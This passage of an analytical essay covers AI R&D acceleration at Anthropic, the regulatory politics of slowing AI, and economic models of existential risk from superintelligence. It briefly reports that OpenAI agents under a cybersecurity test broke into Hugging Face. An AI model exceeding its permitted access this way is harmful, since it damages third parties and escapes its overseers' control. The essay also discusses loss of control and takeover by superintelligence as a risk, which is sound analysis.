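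The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including unreleased models' scores, the computing power used for training, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it free use of their models.

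METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

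METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They attribute about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, but call that figure very uncertain. AI still helps mostly by assisting human researchers rather than by working alone.

Lorica reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and fall to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

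Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic supplied the data and could remove confidential material from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, so evidence that his own company was speeding up was inconvenient for him.

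Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

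Experiments give good reason to distrust such reports. METR (2026) found that open-source developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks with AI in early 2025. In a later study, some of the same developers took 18 percent less time and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both results were consistent with no speed-up. The true gain may have been much larger, because the study missed some of the developers and tasks that AI might have helped most. The tools studied are also older than those Anthropic's staff use now.

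Outside estimates of productivity gains are lower too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported from an earlier model, Claude Mythos, with a 1.6-fold estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a broader survey by METR (2026), participants thought AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

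Individuals could work twelve times as fast while the company moves only twice as fast. This would happen if AI made about 55 percent of the company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. Even if AI did that 55 percent instantly, the company would move only 2.2 times as fast. To go much faster, it would need AI to do the remaining work too. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to a post by Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

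### Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

Doubling the speed of research would halve the wait for superintelligence, but it would not by itself cause an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next come sooner, but improvements may become harder to find.

Suppose each improvement in AI makes research 10 percent faster. If each improvement also takes 5 percent more work than the last, it takes about 95 percent as long. If the first one took a month, an endless series of them would take only 22 months. But if each takes 15 percent more work than the last, it takes about 4.5 percent longer, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

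Evidence from other industries supports this slower pattern. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers. AI could supply far more researchers than any company could hire, but Todd points out that AI progress also requires other inputs, especially computing power. A million AI researchers would achieve much less if they had to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

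METR saw no evidence of shortages of computing power, data or new ideas that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the claim that the speed-up is about to end. But METR's researchers changed their minds several times about possible bottlenecks and are not confident in their assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the assessment, according to thezvi.

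Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

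In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra's extrapolation is a reason to take an early date seriously but a poor basis for expecting one, because it extends about a year of unusually fast progress at one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Modis's objection to Kurzweil applies here too, because the curve may later level off.

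Evidence from models that the public can use should be easier for outsiders to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such models were quickly getting better at abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities were getting harder to measure. As AI improves, it therefore becomes harder to tell how close it is to doing all of AI research.

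Even if a singularity is near, Anthropic's redactions are an argument against the date being fixed. The company said it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and McCandlish worried about giving rivals a roadmap. Withholding the information makes sense only if publishing it could change how soon others reach a singularity.

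## Removing the obstacles

Advocates of acceleration want fewer of the laws, planning rules and voluntary pauses that can delay superintelligence. Some have a general principle for judging which restrictions are justified. Most opponents of AI regulation in Washington never mention it and argue instead from economic growth or the need to stay ahead of China.

### Who has to prove what

Max More, the Extropians' leading thinker, wrote his proactionary principle in reply to the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties include in some form. The Wingspread Declaration, a popular version, holds that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

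More drafted his alternative in 2004 and revised it in 2005, according to The Technium, a blog by the writer Kevin Kelly. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. He argues that they should consider a restriction only if the harm is fairly likely and severe, and that they should give the benefits people would lose as much weight as the harms they would avoid. Econlib (2007), an economics site, traces this to opportunity cost, by which prevented progress is as real a loss as visible damage.

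Max More complains that cautious regulators imagine the worst a new technology could do and assume that nothing bad will happen without it. But infection and hunger already kill people, and poverty makes them ill, so a rule that slows growth can also cause deaths. He says that if everyone had followed the precautionary principle in the past, we would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

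More's objection is a good one against the strictest versions of the precautionary principle. One version he quotes would permit no new technology until scientists prove that it will do no harm, which nobody can prove about anything. His objection is much weaker against the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Because the measures must be cost-effective, an official who follows the declaration also has to consider what a restriction costs.

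Both principles give weight to irreversible harm. Under Rio, it is one of two kinds of damage that justify acting before the science is certain. Under More's principle, decision-makers should put irreversible harms ahead of passing ones, but also immediate threats ahead of distant ones and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones. These rules conflict when a threat could kill everyone but is uncertain and perhaps years away. More's only guidance is to prefer the measure with the highest expected value.

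### From a drug to a superintelligence

Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives in its first year if it works as hoped, but has a 20 percent chance of a hidden side effect. With the side effect, it would save nobody and kill 2,000 people before doctors noticed and withdrew it. Another year of trials would show whether the drug has the side effect. Approving it now would save 8,000 lives and cause 400 deaths on average, so waiting for the trials would mean 7,600 more deaths. If the drug only treated headaches but carried the same risk, waiting would prevent 400 deaths on average.

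More would approve the first drug at once, and he could accept a delay for the second. An official who followed Rio would do the same, because a delay that kills more people than it saves isn't cost-effective. Only someone who followed Wingspread strictly would delay both.

Real regulators don't know that the chance of harm is 20 percent, so it matters who has to find out. American law requires a drug's maker to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. The company has the drug, the data and the profits, so it is well placed to pay for trials. If regulators had to prove harm instead, the company would have a reason not to look for evidence of it.

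The same incentive exists outside medicine. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) observe in *Knowing and acting* that how much people think we should know before acting is likely to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. A company that profits from fossil fuels doesn't suffer all the harm from the contamination they cause, so it does better if everyone acts first and fixes problems later.

The case for approving the first drug quickly relies on doctors noticing the side effect and withdrawing the drug, so it doesn't carry over to superintelligence. More's principle relies on correcting harms after they occur, too. He wants people to learn by acting, and would give less weight to harms they could easily adapt to. He also prefers common-law liability for injuries to bans imposed in advance. But none of these corrections would be possible after human extinction, because they all require survivors.

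Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can save more people than would die because of a delay. Suppose that launching a superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and that a successful one would prevent every other death. Delaying the launch by a year would still save lives on average if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

More's own principle could therefore justify delaying superintelligence, provided the risk is significant. In the Breakthrough Institute's interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, a defender of the proactionary principle allows such exceptions. He treats the principle as the general rule and precaution as a side constraint that officials may impose in a particular case if they can justify it.

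Drug trials produce evidence about side effects while only a few people are exposed. With superintelligence, the clearest evidence of a significant risk might be a disaster, and developers can't prove in advance that one won't happen. Neither side can meet a strict burden of proof, so whichever side bears it loses. The choice between the two principles therefore matters far more for superintelligence than for drugs.

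### State laws and the attempt to override them

No federal law requires developers to prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe before they release it, so American law already puts the burden of proof roughly where More wanted it. State laws are the main threat to this arrangement. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The industry wants federal pre-emption, a national rule that overrides state laws.

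Advocates of pre-emption have had the president's support but have not won over Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that month, the White House published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, whose stated goal was American dominance in AI rather than a singularity. It directed federal agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, to speed up permits for data centres, and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. It also supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

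Republicans in Congress tried again that autumn to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that the administration has no power to override state law in this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

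States have responded differently. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The timing doesn't prove the lawsuits were the reason. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same year, although the CCIA had asked him to veto it.

The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the bill closest to what the industry wants. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an early draft. The bill applies only to developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from giving developers new duties to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more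 protective than the federal one.

The CCIA's economist estimated that pre-emption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects if businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions. The argument does not depend on a singularity occurring.

Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, made a more practical case in a debate on 1 December, which Keith (2026) covers in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He said that some state laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Small businesses find such conflicts especially costly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states need to be able to respond to new risks and that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

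Fiefia's reply is most awkward for people who expect a singularity soon. If they think AI will match people by 2029 and also support three years of pre-emption, they are asking the states not to regulate AI until the most important decisions have been made. The reply is less of a problem for people who expect AI to develop like ordinary software, since the states could still act after the three years.

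### Data centres and the voters

Opponents of data centres may have more power to slow AI than state legislators do, because training and running AI systems takes so much computing power. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives a slightly higher number of successful measures and cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

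Much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity and water. People who vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills may delay a singularity, even if they have never thought about one.

A proactionary might dismiss these votes because More wanted people to judge technology by science rather than "collective emotional reactions". But More also wanted the process to take account of everyone affected and remain open to their input, which would include people who live beside a data centre.

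Congress may still make data centres easier to build. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change how the federal government grants permits and protect other customers from the cost of supplying data centres with electricity. The bill could help advocates of faster technological development if it speeds up permits. Having to pay for their own electricity wouldn't necessarily stop developers from building.

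### What Leading the Future bought

The industry's largest campaign group, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules, and it operates as a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards.

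Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, the network spent about $10 million, mostly on candidates in safe seats. Its riskier choices did badly. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* lists two more Republicans who lost, in North Carolina and Montana, after the network spent over $500,000 on each. The article also says that Brockman backed out of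 giving another $25 million in September. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Stan reports that in October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These defeats are weaker evidence against the industry than they seem. Democrats won both houses of Congress in a national landslide, and most Republicans whom Public First supported in close races lost too. The network's many victories are equally weak evidence of its influence, because candidates in safe seats would have won anyway. The ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted directly on data centres rather than on a party.

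Few of these campaigners talk about a singularity. Leading the Future's strategist Zac Moffatt spoke in September of continuing to "lead the world in AI" while protecting workers and families. The White House makes a similar case. Trump has started saying "super intelligence", but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, notes that he uses it as another word for AI. The main exception is Andreessen, who appeals to Kurzweil's law in his manifesto. Others may share his hopes but think them a poor subject for an election campaign.

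### The builders ask for brakes

By the summer of 2026, many of the people who expected a singularity were asking for ways to slow it down. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

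The letter asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That made it easier to sign, and it had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was therefore supporting a way to slow AI down while its president was one of the largest donors to the campaign for light regulation.

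In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because developers were using it to build its successors. He also cited an attack in July in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving this way could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

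The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. First, each company would let outside evaluators check how it trains and tests its models, with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

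Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them wouldn't address Amodei's main worries, because a model that a company keeps to itself can still help build its successor, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested rather than serving customers.

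In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. Delaying a model after finding a problem is close to More's principle, since it restricts one product for a specific reason. Amodei, however, wanted to limit progress before anyone had found a problem with a particular model.

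### The president's answer

Trump refused to slow AI down. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the voluntary accord, the companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety, but no court can enforce it.

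Both sides could sign on those terms because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules without limiting how fast it builds. The accord therefore comes closest to the first step Amodei asked for and includes nothing like the limits on progress in his second.

He returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now wants a law with at least five central elements and opposes broad pre-emption of state laws. Thezvi agrees that care matters but complains that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and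 so encouraging others to race.

On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. In a passage quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he attacked the "lazy" view within the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that all anyone can do is make it safe. He also said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, an outcome successionists would welcome.

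Meta's Alexandr Wang was reacting to a claim that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's AI. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the hypothesis. Common Dreams described the proof as unverified, so it was weak evidence for such a large conclusion.

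Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Wang did mention Zuckerberg's call for companies to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers instead of making AI improve itself. This might slow research less than it seems, because a company that cut research from half of its computing power to a tenth would have as much for research as before once its total computing power had grown fivefold.

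Others wanted to ban superintelligence altogether, and in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to do so and to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported the ban, which is unlikely, they would be well short of the two-thirds needed to override Trump's veto. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster, since Democrats won full control of six more of them.

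### How advocates answer

Advocates of speed reply that slowing down would delay cures and abundance, and that some discoveries would take people centuries without superintelligence. Andreessen makes the harshest version of this argument, calling delay a form of murder. But Amodei accepts much of the argument. His father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still wants to slow down because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

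Trump's preferred reply is that China would overtake the United States. This argument did little for Republicans in November. The lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, that "beat China" didn't resonate where it needed to. Amodei still takes the argument seriously. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it couldn't use a slowdown to get ahead.

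That condition may make an international agreement harder to reach, because the chip restrictions that would make a slowdown acceptable in Washington give Beijing a reason to reject it. Alberto quotes China's Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American control of the technology.

A more cynical reply is that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Amodei says people have accused him of this for years, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published his first essay. The suspicion is reasonable, but whether a slowdown would help the leaders depends on its form. If every company progressed at half its present speed, a six-month lead would become a one-year lead. If governments instead capped the capability of models, the leaders would have to stop at the cap while their rivals caught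 up.

A better reply is More's principle that nobody should restrict a valuable technology because of a hypothetical danger. The attack on Hugging Face makes this principle harder to use against every restriction, since AI agents have now caused real harm that their developers didn't intend. But the attack doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who followed More could demand better isolation and testing of AI agents while opposing a general slowdown. They would also have a good reason to support Amodei's embedded evaluators, who could gather evidence about the danger without preventing anyone from building AI.

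## Whether speed matters when the future is long

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, and his critics respond by counting the people who would die in the meantime. On the impersonal view, both sides leave out almost all the people at stake, because far more people could live after a successful singularity than are alive now. That is mostly a reason to be careful rather than to hurry, unless hurrying itself makes humanity more likely to survive.

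### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having settled nearby stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. He thought an advanced civilisation could run 10⁴² computing operations a second with the resources around each star, and that simulating a human brain takes at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

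Bostrom also counted only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. With ten billion people around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives for each second of delay, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

If nothing else mattered, bringing this future forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity. But the same numbers make failing to reach it far worse than reaching it late. Suppose the future lasts *T* years and each year is worth the same. If a delay of *d* years raises humanity's chance of reaching that future from *p* to *q*, the rule given earlier favours waiting when

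*q*(*T* − *d*) > *pT*, or *d* < *T*(1 − *p*/*q*)

The number of lives per second does not affect the comparison, because it multiplies both sides. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent is worth a delay of ten million years. Going from 80 to 81 percent is worth about 12 million years, and going from 50 to 51 percent is worth almost 20 million. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by as little as one in a hundred million.

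Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should minimise existential risk and not worry about the speed of progress. He used his title to mean the value lost through delay, but later writers often use it for the loss that extinction would cause, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes. He already thought that someone who takes the person-affecting view would have to care about speed as well as risk, and he worked out that case in 2026.

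The ten-million-year figure depends on giving people in the distant future the same weight as people alive today. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a billion years of good life are worth only a hundred undiscounted years, and the last percentage point of safety is worth a delay of one year. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because future suffering is as real as present suffering.

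The figure also holds only if humanity is safe while it waits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year. If superintelligence would protect us from them, the expected loss from facing this risk for another year could be more than a thousand times the loss from the delay itself. A percentage point of safety would then be worth about 8,700 years of delay if the natural risk were that high, and more if it were lower. Human-made dangers could shorten this much further, to only about ten years if they add up to 0.1 percent a year.

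So the impersonal view can favour speed, but only because we might go extinct while we wait. The lost time itself makes a negligible difference.

### Weighing one risk against another

Damon Binder's 2021 essay, mentioned earlier for its conclusion that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, compares these two dangers directly. He assumes that a good outcome is so valuable that we can ignore everything before it, so all that matters is the chance of getting there. If the background risk is *b* a year and the transition risk after *t* years is *p*(*t*), that chance is

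e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

Waiting lowers the chance that humanity survives until launch but, if safety research succeeds, raises the chance that it survives the transition. If the transition risk falls at a continuous rate *r*, and *b* is humanity's yearly chance of dying out before launch, the best time to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *r*). Bostrom's model for people now alive has almost the same rule, but uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's.

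That substitution makes the optimal wait much longer. Suppose the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, the optimal wait is eight months. In Binder's, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, it is about 29 years, by which time the transition risk is just under 1 percent. Humanity would run a background risk of almost 3 percent over those years, but its overall chance of survival would rise from 80 to 96 percent.

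Under the model, a reckless launch can also be the best choice. If the background risk never falls, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so any chance of success is better than none. If safety research stalled with the transition risk at 90 percent, Binder's rule would be to launch at once. This assumes that only superintelligence can ever end the background risk, and that better treaties, vaccines or settlements beyond Earth could not.

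Binder points out that governments may use a different *b*. A government that fears a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch at a transition risk of about 9 percent. He worries that publishing a safety technique could backfire by reducing the risk to a level that such a government would accept but humanity shouldn't.

### Ord's shifted curve

Binder treats superintelligence as a single decision, but many accelerationists want faster progress in everything. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), asks what would happen if science, technology, wealth and morality all moved ahead by one year and stayed ahead.

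He draws quality of life as a curve that rises over time. Advancing progress shifts the whole curve to the left, so life is better at almost every date. Whether this is a gain overall depends on what determines when humanity ends. Humanity might end on a fixed date, whatever it has invented by then, or when it reaches a certain stage of progress. In the second case, advancing progress also makes the end come sooner.

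Suppose that quality of life would otherwise rise from 1 to 5 over humanity's last five years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress as usual | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, end also a year earlier | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

If speeding up progress by a year leaves humanity's end date unchanged, people trade a year at the lowest quality for an extra year at the highest. If the end also comes a year earlier, they lose the first year and get nothing in return. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer.

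The death of the Sun or an asteroid strike would come at the same time however fast we progress. A nuclear war, exhausted resources or a civilisation's slow decay might come sooner if progress is faster. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. He complains that economists rarely ask, because they usually assume in their models that progress continues forever, which leaves out the year that would be lost if the end came a year sooner. He finds this "troublingly reminiscent of a Ponzi scheme".

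However, one of the two possible errors is worse than the other. In the example, advancing progress gains 5 if the end date is fixed and loses only 1 if it moves. Advancing progress is therefore worthwhile in expectation if the chance of a fixed date is greater than one in six, the ratio of the current quality of life to the quality in the extra year. A better future lowers this threshold, which strengthens the case for faster progress. But the gain is still only one good year, so if humanity could last a billion years, even a tiny effect on its chance of doing so matters more.

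Ord says he isn't arguing against progress, which he thinks may well be better than standing still. But he warns that advocates can't answer him by praising particular technologies, because if advancing everything together is bad and advancing vaccines is good, then advancing the rest must be even worse. He suggests that people might speed up moral and institutional progress instead, and perhaps even slow down technology. An accelerationist who wants to remove institutions that slow technology wants nearly the opposite.

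### Getting through the danger faster

In Ord's example, disaster comes when technology reaches a particular level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead assume that each level of technology carries a yearly risk of disaster for as long as people remain there. This assumption supports the best argument for acceleration on the impersonal view. If dangerous levels of technology lead to a safe one, people should move through the dangerous levels faster so that they spend less time at risk.

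Suppose humanity faces fifty years at a risk of 0.1 percent a year, then fifty years at 0.4 percent, and is safe afterwards. The cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.25), or about 78 percent. If humanity goes through both stages twice as fast, the cumulative risk halves and the chance of survival rises to 88 percent. The more dangerous technologies would arrive 25 years sooner, so people living then might think the acceleration was a mistake. Stopping at the first stage would carry as much cumulative risk after 250 years as going through both stages at the original speed, even though it would look safer. After a thousand years, the chance of survival would be only 37 percent.

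In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, catastrophe is certain if technology never becomes safe, with or without a burst of faster progress. If technology does become safe, faster progress helps avoid catastrophe. They therefore think people who fear for the long-term future should usually want faster progress.

Economic growth may also make people safer in the long run. As people get richer, they value another car or holiday less and staying alive more, so they will give up more consumption to reduce danger. On this argument, risk rises while people are poor and spend little on safety, then falls once they are rich enough to spend more. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have applied similar reasoning to pollution.

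How well this works depends on a number, γ (gamma), that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so well-being approaches a ceiling. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1 and safety spending is effective enough to keep up with the dangers of new technology.

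In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, the risk today is about 0.1 percent a year, and it keeps rising for about another 25 years before it falls. Humanity's chance of survival is about 65 percent. A sudden leap of ten years' progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the formula above, that gain is worth about 11 million years of a billion-year future, compared with the ten years the leap saves directly. The economists chose some of the numbers to make the illustration clear, so the simulation isn't a forecast.

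The argument improved between versions. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner claimed that even a short stagnation could do great harm, but conceded that catastrophe might be unavoidable under some assumptions. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of that draft, found some strong objections and advised readers not to change their views much because of it. The December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), says the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

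### When speed makes things worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when everything that affects risk accelerates, including the defences. It need not hold if dangerous technology speeds up and safety doesn't. In one of their counterexamples, the risk at each moment is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², because safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain.

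Funding faster AI chips doesn't automatically speed up alignment research or governments. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI takeoff that lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A year's pause at the start adds 0.018 to the cumulative risk, because even the first systems are slightly dangerous. But safety research done during the pause cuts the remaining risk from 1.386 to 0.493, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 40 percent. That 40 percent is a judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match it. The example therefore illustrates how a pause could help but is not evidence of how much it would.

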